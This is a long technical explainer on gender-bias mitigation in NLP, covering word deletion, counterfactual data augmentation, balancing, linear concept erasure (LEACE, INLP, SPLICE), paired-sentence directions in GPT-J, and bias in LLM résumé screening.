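Deleting gendered words from the text requires only a short word list and the person's name. It takes almost no compute and needs no gender labels. The deletions break the grammar, but the accuracy of all three profession classifiers stayed roughly the same. The weakness is that "husband" is not on the list and still suggests that the subject is a woman.

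To measure how much gender information was left, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the edited biographies, using the sample described earlier, which is balanced within each profession. A classifier based only on which words occur was right 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on BERT's vectors for unedited biographies exceed 99% accuracy. Deletion therefore removes most of the gender signal, but the biographies of women and men in the same profession still differ noticeably.

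The true-positive-rate gaps shrank too, though some professions still had very large ones. The remaining gaps still followed the stereotypes. Across professions, deletion lowered the correlation between the gap and the share of women only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74, depending on the classifier.

The recurrent network gives each word a weight that indicates how much the word contributes to the prediction. The words that contributed most to predicting gender after deletion were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The profession classifier gave "women" more weight when De-Arteaga and colleagues trained it on edited biographies, apparently as a substitute for the missing pronouns. Adding these five words to the list would be easy, but many other words correlate weakly with gender, and deleting all of them would leave very little text.

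Deleting words only from the training data can also backfire. The network trained without "she" gave the word more weight in unedited test biographies than the network trained with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the network's pre-trained word embeddings, which already contain information about words missing from the training text. An engineer who trains on edited biographies should therefore edit new ones the same way.

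### Swapping gender to make a mirrored copy

Instead of hiding gender, an engineer can make it uninformative. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, called their version *counterfactual data augmentation*. If D is the original dataset of texts x with labels y, and c is a function that swaps gendered words, the new training set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}

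Each text appears twice, once as written and once with the genders swapped, and both copies have the same label. Suppose 91 of 100 nurses are women. After the swap there are 200 nurses' biographies, 100 with female words and 100 with male ones, so "she" no longer helps predict that someone is a nurse. Unswapped words, such as "clinic", also appear equally often with "she" and "he".

The method needs a list of word pairs but no gender labels. A simple dictionary swap turns Ana's biography into:

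> Mr. Ana Reyes earned his Spinster of Science in 2007. He runs a clinic with his wife.

Lu and colleagues' list includes the pair "bachelor" and "spinster". *Bias in Bios* contains many academic degrees, and *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives an example in which a dictionary swap turns someone's bachelor's degrees into a "Spinster of Science" and a "Spinster of Nursing".

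Lu and colleagues added some grammatical rules. The word "her" becomes "him" or "his" depending on its role in the sentence, and words that refer to a named person stay as they are, so that Queen Elizabeth doesn't become King Elizabeth. The second rule makes the method nearly useless for biographies. In Ana's biography, "Mrs." and "she" would stay, and the only changes would be from "Bachelor of Science" to "Spinster of Science" and from "husband" to "wife".

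They tested the method on coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. They measured bias as the difference in a model's score when "he" replaces "she" in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late". Training on the mirrored data reduced this difference by 66% in one model, and accuracy rose from 67.2 to 67.4 on the standard measure. In a small language model, the simple swap reduced bias by 85% and the version with grammatical rules by 46%, with hardly any loss of predictive ability. Part of the simple swap's advantage comes from the test, which uses the same swap to create its sentence pairs.

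Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, pointed out that the rule about named people can make bias worse. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he", the copy meant to mirror it is identical to the original, so the model is trained on the association between "he" and "executive" twice.

Their solution was to swap the names as well. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired each with a name that is about as common and about as exclusive to one gender. Both conditions matter. If the method paired John with Taylor, which both women and men use, many swaps wouldn't change the gender. If it paired James with a rare name such as Sybil, Sybil would appear almost entirely in texts originally about men and would become a new sign of them. Software that recognizes names in context keeps the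 method from swapping "rose" or "mark" when they are ordinary words. With a suitable partner for Ana, the biography now reads:

> Mr. Luis Reyes earned his Spinster of Science in 2007. He runs a clinic with his wife.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also stopped duplicating the text. They swapped each document with a probability of one half and kept only the result, which gives about the same balance as duplication. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that a mirrored copy roughly doubles the training data and that lists of word pairs can take a lot of work to collect. Duplication also produces odd statistics, since nearly every word then occurs an even number of times.

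They trained word embeddings on the edited text and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test. The clusters matched the words' original gender leanings 58% less closely for a collection of news articles and 39% less closely for Wikipedia. A nonlinear classifier still recovered the leanings of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia embedding. Some of this may not be a failure, because "engineer" and "car" would probably be close together even if gender had never influenced either word, so a classifier trained on the leaning of one can predict the other's.

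Some words, such as "breastfeed", have no sensible counterpart of the other gender, so a swapped biography may describe a man who breastfed his children. Lu and colleagues' list also pairs "manager" with "manageress", as if "manager" were a male word, although most people no longer use it that way.

### Swapping in languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing one noun usually means changing the words around it. The skilled engineer is "el ingeniero experto" if he is a man and "la ingeniera experta" if she is a woman, so a dictionary that only replaces "ingeniero" produces an ungrammatical phrase. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a swap that works in four steps:

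1. Analyze the sentence to find each word's grammatical properties and which words depend on which.
2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other words now have to change.
4. Generate the new form of each of those words.

Step 3 uses a probability model over the words' grammatical tags:

probability of the tags ∝ product over all linked words i and j of φ(tag of i) × ψ(tag of i, tag of j)

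The factor φ is larger if a word keeps its original tag, which discourages unnecessary changes. The factor ψ is larger if the tags of two linked words agree, such as when an adjective and its noun are both feminine. The most probable set of tags therefore changes little beyond what the grammar requires. The model learns ψ from ordinary sentences with grammatical annotations, so nobody has to write pairs of masculine and feminine sentences to train it.

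The method produced the right form for about 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences per language plus the swapped copies. They measured stereotyping by how much more probability a model assigns to phrases like "the good engineer" in the masculine than in the feminine, on a logarithmic scale. The method reduced this measure by an average factor of 2.5 across many nouns and four languages, with factors ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

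For the Spanish word for engineer, the measure fell from 3.7 to 2.0. The dictionary swap left it at about 3.8 and damaged the model's grammar, making the incorrect "el ingeniera bueno" more probable than the correct "el ingeniero bueno". The better method can still fail when a sentence calls one person "an engineer and writer". Nouns joined by "and" can refer to different people, so the method may make the engineer a woman and leave the writer a man.

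### Rewriting the text

A third option is to replace gendered words with neutral ones, which keeps the text readable:

> This person earned their Bachelor of Science in 2007. They run a clinic with their spouse.

Rules can replace gendered words in large text collections. Bartl and Leavy, in *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, rewrote a collection of about 250 million tokens, changing "he" and "she" to "they" and replacing 91 gendered nouns, so that "fireman" became "firefighter". They first tried a neural rewriter, but it often turned email addresses, digits and rare words into nonsense. The rules avoid that problem but can make a sentence ambiguous. In one example, a man named Zachary opposes commitments because of his parents' troubled relationship. After the rewriting, "they" oppose commitments, which could mean the parents. The rewritten text also keeps his first name, which still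 suggests his gender.

Word embeddings trained on the neutral text were only slightly less gendered. A classifier was 96% accurate at separating the 1,000 words with the strongest gender leanings, compared with 98% for the original text. Bartl and Leavy measured how closely male and female words were associated with stereotyped topics, and all five associations weakened. But relative to how much individual words vary, only the association involving computer science and childcare was clearly weaker, and those involving mathematics and science were stronger. The rewritten text contains no "he" or "she", so the embedding has no vectors for them.

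Saran and George removed more gender cues in *Bias Aware AI*. They neutralized titles and pronouns, replaced names with "This person" and changed words such as "daughter" to "child". A classifier that only counts words still identified gender in Wikipedia biographies with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 70% for always guessing "man". Their other results are less impressive than they look. On a second collection of biographies, the language model LLaMA-2 was right 82.8% of the time, about as often as always guessing "man" would be, since 83% of those biographies are about men. Saran and George nevertheless call this result well above chance.

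They also traced one of the remaining cues in *New York Times* obituaries, the word "air", which their classifier treated as a sign that the subject was a man. In men's obituaries, 63.5% of the uses of "air" were in military phrases, mostly "air force", compared with about 10% in women's. A rewriter could delete "air force" to hide the subject's gender, but readers would lose a fact about the person's life.

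Language models can avoid many of the mistakes that word lists make. The model in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* changed Amy to Frank and correctly left "Bachelor of Science" unchanged. In the same biography, however, it changed a bachelor's degree in nursing to a master's. The new sentence is fluent, so a reader would be much less likely to notice this mistake than a word-list error such as "Spinster of Science". It is also worse for isolating gender, because the man now has a higher degree than the woman he is supposed to match.

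Parihar and colleagues filter the sentences they generate. For each sentence, they sample several rephrasings, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how widely the probability is spread over the different meanings. They discard the 30% of sentences with the widest spread, reasoning that these are ambiguous or too hard for the smaller model to learn from. The filter catches confusing sentences but probably misses fluent ones that contain a wrong fact. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that it may also discard complex examples worth keeping, and that generating the text with a large model requires more computation.

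Rewriters can also learn from human edits. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a language model on pairs of sentences, raising the probability of a version edited by a person relative to one generated by GPT-4. This needs no list of gendered words, but people have to edit the examples, and the rewriter learns whatever those editors consider biased.

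### Balancing the examples

Balancing leaves Ana's biography exactly as it was and changes how much it counts. Suppose a training set has 1,000 nurses, 910 women and 90 men. There are three ways to balance it:

- *Subsampling* keeps all 90 men and a random 90 of the women. Ana's biography has about a one in ten chance of surviving.
- *Oversampling* keeps everyone and repeats each man's biography about ten times.
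- *Reweighting* multiplies each person's contribution to the training loss by N / (G × n), where N is the number of examples, G the number of groups and n the size of the person's group. Each woman counts 0.55 times and each man 5.6 times, so both groups have a total weight of 500.

All three require gender and profession labels for the training examples, which deletion and swapping do not. Subsampling reduces the compute needed for training but in this case discards 82% of the nurses. The other two keep all the data but depend heavily on a few people. If several of the 90 men work in the same hospital, the classifier may learn that male nurses mention that hospital.

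None of them works if a group is empty. The nurse-and-professor training set has no male nurses, so n is zero, the formula is undefined, and there are no examples to repeat. Swapping can at least turn Ana's biography into an imitation of a male nurse's.

Balancing can also be limited to the last layer of a network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network on all the available data without correcting for anything. They then replace its last layer with a new one trained on a smaller, balanced set. Because the last layer is a linear classifier, this retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with more than a million images. To use more of the data, they repeat the retraining on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

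One of their tests used photographs of celebrities labeled by hair color, in which gender is the misleading cue. Blond men make up 1% of the photographs. An ordinary network had an average accuracy of 95.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 46.9%. A new last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3% and lowered the average to 91.3%. Training the whole network on a balanced subsample gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, so discarding most of the data before the main training was unnecessary and may have been slightly harmful.

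This works because the network learns the relevant features even when it relies more on the misleading ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On test pictures with mixed backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, it was 94%, so the network had learned to recognize the birds themselves.

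A new last layer still needs some examples from every group, including any group missing from the original training data. It also can't use a feature that the network never learned. In one experiment, the researchers combined photographs of cars and trucks with handwritten digits that always matched the vehicle type in training. The digits were a very simple but misleading cue, and the network didn't learn the difference between the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to recover it.

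### What these changes do inside the model

Retraining the last layer leaves every representation unchanged, so it can make a classifier fairer without removing any information about gender. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested whether changing the training data alters the representations when the whole network is trained on it. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict professions from the original *Bias in Bios* and from three edited versions.

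They measured how easily a linear probe could learn gender from the resulting vectors. The probe trains on increasingly large parts of the data, starting with 2%, and predicts labels it has not yet seen. The better its predictions, the fewer bits are needed to encode the true labels given those predictions. *Compression* is how many times shorter this encoding is than one made without the vectors, so higher compression means gender is easier to extract.

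Orgad and colleagues then froze each network and trained a new last layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. If the data change had removed gender from the representation, the new layer should have had little gender information to use. The table gives averages over ten or more training runs. The gaps are absolute differences in true-positive rate between genders, averaged over the 28 professions.

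| Training data | Compression | Profession accuracy | Average gap (points) | Average gap with a new last layer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 86.1% | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Oversampled | 8.5 | 85.2% | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Subsampled | 3.6 | 86.1% | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Gendered words deleted | 1.7 | 85.1% | 7.2 | 7.1 |

Subsampling produced the fairest classifier, but gender was almost as easy to extract as before, and much of the gap came back with the new last layer. The stereotyped pattern also came back almost entirely, as the correlation between the gap and a profession's share of women, which had fallen from 0.76 to 0.32, rose to 0.70. Deletion reduced the gap less at first, but it made gender much harder to extract, and the gap didn't return. Oversampling made gender easier to extract than in the original network, and with a new last layer its gap was the largest of the four.

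Orgad and colleagues also tested how much the last layer alone affects the gap. They froze RoBERTa before it had learned anything about professions and trained only a linear classifier on top. Subsampling the classifier's training data cut the average gap from 11.0 to 5.8 points, even though the representations stayed the same. Deleting gendered words from the training data didn't reduce the gap in this setup.

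This matters most when one team trains a network and another reuses it. A company that controls the whole system may be satisfied with a balanced last layer. But if it publishes the network as "debiased" and someone else trains a new classifier on it with ordinary data, the bias is likely to return. Measuring the gap before publication would not reveal this risk. Probing for gender would give some warning, though far from a precise one. Across the training runs, compression explained 5% of the variation in the size of the gap before the last layer was replaced and 45% afterwards. With DeBERTa, another language model, it explained none of the variation before and 20% afterwards.

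Swapping seems to change the network more deeply than balancing does, although Orgad and colleagues tested it only on coreference. They measured how much better a model did on sentences that fit stereotypes about professions than on sentences that contradict them. Swapping reduced this difference from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After they retrained the last layer on the original data, the difference was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the ordinary model. Swapping also made the stereotypical gender of a profession harder to extract, with compression falling from 2.0 to 1.5. Removing names without swapping anything made that gender slightly easier to extract, and with a retrained last layer the model was more biased than one trained on the original text.

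## Why does an eraser need data that isolate gender?

An eraser removes whatever separates the women from the men in the examples used to fit it. If most of the women but few of the men are nurses, it also removes some information about profession. Removing only gender therefore requires examples in which the women and men don't differ systematically in other ways.

### The same eraser fitted on two datasets

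A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each person's vector has two entries:

x₁ = g + noise

x₂ = p + noise

Here g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and p is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors. The noise in each entry is normally distributed with variance 1 and independent of everything else. Gender affects only x₁ and profession affects only x₂, so a perfect eraser would remove x₁ and keep x₂.

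LEACE does exactly this if the engineer fits it on balanced data. The women's average is (1, 0) and the men's is (−1, 0), so they differ only in the first entry. LEACE removes that entry and leaves x₂, whose correlation with profession is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Because of the noise, this correlation was no higher before the erasure.

Now suppose that gender and profession have a correlation of 0.8 in the fitting data, which means that 90% of the people are female nurses or male professors. The averages are now (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8). LEACE has to make them equal, and the only combination of the two entries that survives is

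x₂ − 0.8x₁ = p − 0.8g + noise

On this data, its covariance with profession is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 and its variance is 2, so its correlation with profession is 0.36/√2, or about 0.25. The two erasers each delete one direction, but the second also removes most of the information about profession.

The second eraser doesn't reliably hide gender either. LEACE subtracted 0.8g to cancel the link between profession and gender in its fitting data. Balanced data don't have that link, so the subtraction itself makes the remainder correlate with gender, at −0.44.

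The table shows how this affects a profession classifier. In each case, the engineer trains the classifier on the confounded data with linear regression and tests it on all four groups.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy for female nurses and male professors | Accuracy for male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|
| Both entries, no erasure | 91% | 64% |
| Vectors from the eraser fitted on confounded data | 56% | 92% |
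| Vectors from the eraser fitted on balanced data | 84% | 84% |

The eraser fitted on confounded data lowers worst-group accuracy from 64% to 56%. The worst group also changes, because the classifier now does badly on people who fit the stereotype.

At a correlation of 1, as in the nurse-and-professor training set, the remainder is x₂ − x₁. Gender and profession cancel out on that data and leave only noise, so a classifier trained on the remainder has nothing to learn from. LEACE can't do better, because every nurse in the data is female and every professor is male, which makes it impossible to separate gender from profession using the labels.

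The clean eraser leaves x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8/√2, or 0.57, with gender on the confounded data. A probe can therefore predict gender correctly for about 77% of people by estimating their profession. The worse eraser has no linear leakage on the confounded data, so it would score better on a leakage test there. This is another reason to measure leakage on balanced data.

The same confusion can appear in the text a model writes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a transformation that gives GPT-2's vectors for men's biographies the same average and covariance as those for women's, in order to make the model continue a man's biography as a woman's. Earlier work found that such a transformation, fitted on Bias in Bios, can also change the person's profession.

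### Why a gender probe also learns profession

In the example, the eraser goes wrong because profession helps to predict gender. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use profession even when this doesn't improve its accuracy.

Their proof concerns classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose the gender features alone separate women from men perfectly. If profession helps to separate the people closest to the boundary, putting a little weight on profession moves them further from it. This widens the margin, so the trained probe uses profession too, and INLP then projects out a direction that mixes gender with profession.

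Suppose a gender probe gives a weight of 2 to a vector's first entry, which encodes gender, and a weight of 1 to its second, which encodes profession. A female nurse has the vector (3, 1) and a male nurse has (−3, 1). Projecting out the probe's direction turns these into (0.2, −0.4) and (−1, 2). A classifier that uses only the second entry labels both people nurses before the projection. Afterwards it labels the woman a professor and the man a nurse, so the attempt to remove gender has made its output depend on gender.

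Kumar and colleagues turned this into a sanity check, in which removing a concept from a classifier that doesn't use it should change nothing. They trained such "clean" classifiers only on examples with a single value of the concept, then ran INLP with the classifier frozen. In one task, the classifier had to recognize whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried between the task and the concept, except when the two were unrelated. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% under the same conditions.

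Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the misleading concept. When the two labels matched 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped in INLP's seventh round, where a careful user would stop. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

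These results also cast doubt on using erasure to find out what a model relies on, because accuracy fell even though the classifier had never used the concept. The collapse was complete partly because INLP keeps deleting directions. LEACE deletes only one direction for gender, but the two-entry example shows that deleting even one can do serious damage.

### Repairs that use profession labels

If the data contain some counterexamples, an engineer who has labels for both gender and profession can often fix the eraser by computing the difference between women and men within each profession and averaging the results. In the two-entry example with a correlation of 0.8, the difference between all women and all men is (2, 1.6). The difference between female and male nurses is (2, 0), which isolates gender, and the difference is the same for professors. This method is a form of balancing, and like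 all balancing it fails when a group is empty.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed a different repair called SPLICE. It looks for the matrix A that changes the vectors least under two conditions:

AΣ_XZ = 0 and AΣ_XY = Σ_XY

The table Σ_XZ holds the covariances of the vector's entries with gender, and Σ_XY holds their covariances with profession. LEACE imposes the first condition. The second requires the covariances with profession to stay unchanged, which determines where the edited vectors end up. LEACE makes that choice only to keep the edit small.

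SPLICE can't restore information that the first condition has already removed. In the two-entry example, it keeps the same remainder as LEACE, x₂ − 0.8x₁, and multiplies it by 1/0.36 to bring the covariance with profession back to 1. The noise grows by the same factor, so the variance of the second entry rises from 2 to about 15 and its correlation with profession is still 0.25. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in general, a linear classifier refit without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE or mean projection.

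The choice does matter with regularization, because the classifier then relies more on directions with a large spread. Holstege and colleagues refitted a regularized classifier to separate professors from other people in Bias in Bios, and varied how strongly profession depended on gender in the training data. The stronger the dependence, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE in average and worst-group accuracy on balanced test data.

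It also matters when the rest of the model stays frozen. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama language models sentences about people in various jobs and measured what made "he" more likely than "she" as the next word. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the link between "plumber" and men, but keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a one-unit rise in a job's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. After either LEACE or SPLICE, the factor was close to 1, which means almost no effect. The factor for factual gender was originally 15.71, and it became 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE. So SPLICE protected the facts but also made the model rely on them considerably more than before. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the factual factor fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLICE. Evidently, the model's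 behavior can change even when a covariance is kept fixed. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort the vectors and sometimes fails in middle layers.

A more recent comparison found no benefit from SPLICE over LEACE for worst-group accuracy. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested seven erasers, including SPLICE under its later name, SPLINCE. On their version of Bias in Bios, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% before erasure, 59.5% after LEACE and 59.0% after SPLICE. On photographs of birds, where the background is the misleading cue, both methods lowered it from 56.5% to 13.7%. But on one set of tweets, erasure raised it from 39.2% to about 50%.

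Pont and Garth then added a step before the erasure. They trained a transformation of the vectors that keeps the task and the concept predictable but reduces how much erasing one harms the other. With this step, LEACE reached 81.6% on the biographies and 74.5% on the birds. The average gain across all seven erasers and four datasets was 21.9 points. This suggests that much of the damage came from how the vectors mixed task and concept information. But the transformation needs labels for both, and the comparison kept leakage low only for linear probes, so nonlinear probes may still predict the concept.

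The same problem occurs with other concepts in images. In a large collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties mostly appear on men, so the vectors fitted for beards and neckties point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust such directions until they are at right angles while keeping each one predictive of its own concept. In the two-entry example with a correlation of 0.8, the average differences for gender and profession are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98, although the true directions are at right angles. But a right angle alone doesn't identify the true pair, because rotating both directions together keeps the angle between them the same.

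All these repairs separate gender only from labeled properties. Women's and men's biographies may also differ in length, in the hospitals they mention, or in how often they describe part-time work. To hold all of these constant, an engineer needs different data.

### Building an isolating dataset

The usual solution is to write each text in two versions that differ only in gender. The average difference is then

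Δ = average of (vector for the female version − vector for the male version)

Anything that affects both vectors equally, such as profession, length or writing style, cancels out in the difference Δ, even if nobody labeled it.

The simplest source of pairs is a *template*, a sentence with a blank for the gendered word. Templates give clean pairs, but a few short patterns don't cover much of the language. Another option is to swap the gendered words in ordinary text, such as web pages. This gives much more variety, but automatic swapping introduces mistakes.

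More specialized pairs need more care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that judge how urgently emergency patients need treatment, swaps the patient's gender and first name. The complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies stay the same. The audit excludes pregnancy-related cases and complaints about organs such as the ovaries or prostate, because a swap would make no medical sense. Names can also suggest race, so the new name comes from a pool that matches the patient's race. To help show which cue a model responds to, the audit also includes versions that change only the gender words or only the name, with 9,346 pairs for each. The audit uses its pairs to measure bias, but an engineer could fit an eraser on pairs made the same way.

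Language models can now build pairs too. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used the model Kimi-K3 to build pairs of questions that differ in whether a model should decline to answer. Kimi-K3 found the decisive phrase in a question, replaced it with one of the opposite kind and checked the result. For example, a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* was paired with the same question about a novel that doesn't exist.

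They computed a mean-difference direction from 64 such pairs and added it to or subtracted it from the vectors of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. This direction had a larger effect on how often the model declined than one computed from two unrelated collections of questions. The result held for ambiguous questions, unanswerable questions and harmful requests. It fits the idea that pairs give a cleaner direction, but the test questions were built the same way as the pairs, which favored the paired direction. A larger effect on behavior also doesn't prove that the direction contains only the intended concept.

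Even a perfect pair isolates gender only in the text. A model may represent "nurse" more strongly after "she works at the hospital" than after "he works at the hospital", and Δ then includes this difference too. The model may have linked gender and profession before the engineer collected any data. Removing the difference may suit someone who wants fair decisions, but not someone who wants to remove gender and leave profession alone.

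### Two ways to use the pairs

With an isolating dataset, an engineer can run the model once on each text, subtract to find the gender direction, and project it out, without profession labels. In the two-entry example, the pairs give the direction (1, 0) however strongly gender and profession are correlated in the biographies, so the eraser works even if the training set has no male nurses. This method is very simple, so it is a good baseline for more complicated erasers.

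The engineer can also add the pairs to the training data, as in counterfactual augmentation, but the classifier can still learn to use gender from the original biographies. Suppose gender and profession match perfectly in the biographies, and the engineer adds an equal number of balanced examples. The overall correlation falls to 0.5, but a linear regression on the two entries still gives gender 29% as much weight as profession. A direction computed from the pairs alone is unaffected by the correlation in the biographies.

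A stricter version penalizes the network for representing the two members of a pair differently:

training loss + λ × ‖vector for the female version − vector for the male version‖²

Kumar and colleagues recommend this kind of training as an alternative to probe-based removal. The two examples in a good pair have the same task features, so the penalty doesn't push the network to discard those features. But the training removes only the differences that appear in the pairs. If the pairs contain pronouns but no names, the network can keep treating "Maria" and "Mario" differently.

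The quality of the pairs also limits how many an engineer can use. Parihar and colleagues discarded generated sentences that were too uncertain, and found that discarding 30% balanced lower bias and fluent language better than discarding 20% or 40%.

### Directions from paired sentences in GPT-J

In an online post, Fabien Roger, who worked at SaferAI, tested whether directions from simple templates carry over to other kinds of text. He used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, and fitted the directions on text from five handwritten patterns. In one pattern, the model tends to continue "She took" with "her" and "He took" with "his".

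Roger judged a direction d by *activation patching*, which combines two runs of the model:

1. Run the model on "but her favorite color is" and on "but his favorite color is".
2. At one layer, take the part of the first sentence's vectors that lies along d.
3. Combine it with the rest of the second sentence's vectors.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and see whether they predict what the model would say after "her".

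If d carries all the gender information that the later layers use, the output should match the output for the first sentence. Roger's method, *Causal Direction Extraction*, uses gradient descent to find the direction that makes the two outputs as similar as possible. It selects a direction by its effect on what the model writes, unlike an ordinary probe, which is trained to predict gender.

The harder test sentences depended on stereotypes. In one, the model had to choose "she" or "he" after reading that Arden loves to dance, or loves to fight. Directions from ordinary probes did poorly. R-LACE generalized to the harder sentences and to some extent to French ones, although its fitting data were all in English. Causal Direction Extraction did slightly better than R-LACE and also worked on French. The French results make it unlikely that the direction merely swaps one English word for another.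 The Arden sentences also show that the direction carries some of the model's stereotypes, since neither "dance" nor "fight" is a gendered word.

Roger notes that a direction capturing gender and a lot of other information would still score perfectly on this test, because patching measures only whether the direction carries enough information. Roger therefore also tested the gender directions on sentences about politics and facts, where they should have no effect. R-LACE's direction caused slightly more disruption there at one layer, but Roger suspected this was a fluke.

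The method also worked less well for concepts that are harder to put into pairs. For the difference between the American political left and right, Roger wrote a third as many sentences as for gender. The resulting direction worked poorly and affected the gender tests.

Roger later added a note reporting that Causal Direction Extraction worked much less well on web text with automatically swapped pronouns and names, while projecting out the mean difference still worked reasonably well. The note includes no explanation, but averaging has an advantage when swaps go wrong. If a swap fails and leaves a text unchanged, the two vectors are identical and their difference is zero. Ten such failures in a hundred make Δ 10% shorter but don't change its direction. Causal Direction Extraction has to reproduce every change in the model's output, including those caused by bad swaps, so errors probably affect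 it more.

The note also reports that ablating the gender direction didn't consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. A direction can control pronouns without causing the model's biased answers.

### Hiring decisions

In a more practical test, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked language models whether to invite job candidates to an interview. The models saw each of 111 real information technology résumés with different names and pronouns, and bias was measured as the difference in interview rates between the groups these indicated. Every prompt used one of four wordings to tell the models not to discriminate.

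These instructions worked with simple prompts, and the four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested had less than 2 points of bias. Differences of up to 12 points appeared when they added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias for Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, rose from 2 to 11 points. In every model that showed a bias, the bias favored Black over white candidates and women over men, and it was generally smaller for gender than for race.

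To find the race and gender directions, Karvonen and Marks used a synthetic dataset that Tamkin and colleagues had made in 2023 to study discrimination. It has 116 short scenarios written by a language model, such as decisions about jobs and credit. Each scenario appears with different races and genders, so neither is tied to a particular kind of decision. At every layer, Karvonen and Marks computed the difference between the groups' average vectors, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u for each property. They then changed every vector v in the network as follows:

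v′ = v − (u · v − b)u

The number b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If women average 12 and men 10, the eraser moves every vector to position 11 along u. An ordinary projection would move them all to 0, which may be far from the positions later layers normally receive. In early trials, setting the position to zero severely damaged the two Gemma-3 models, whose vectors are unusually large.

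The edit reduced the bias to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all, even though the directions came from scenarios that looked unlike the résumés. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier, less successful attempt to remove race from two smaller models. It cut bias by only about half and generalized poorly to new prompt templates.

For résumés that differ only in name and pronouns, a data-based baseline would do even better, because deleting those words makes the two versions identical and the measured bias zero. Karvonen and Marks also ran a more informative test, in which they removed the names and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Models again favored candidates whose college suggested they were Black, and the edit removed most of this bias too. An employer could also delete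 colleges, but they are legitimate information about a candidate. The test covered only race, so it doesn't show whether the gender direction handles indirect cues equally well.

The table shows the downside. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The acceptance rate is the share of all candidates invited to an interview when the prompt included company details.

| Model | MMLU before and after | Acceptance rate before and after |
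|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

General knowledge declined little, except in the smallest model. With the simple prompts, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the table mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the last row. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group to the level of the higher increases the average by only 6 points, but Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient toward everyone. A company that hires from a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust its threshold.

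The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses the same data. In an online discussion, a reader asked whether fine-tuning the models on the synthetic scenarios would generalize as well as the directions did. Nobody had tried it, and the reply was that it would be a good test but might not work, because the models were already unbiased on those simple scenarios, so training on them would change little.

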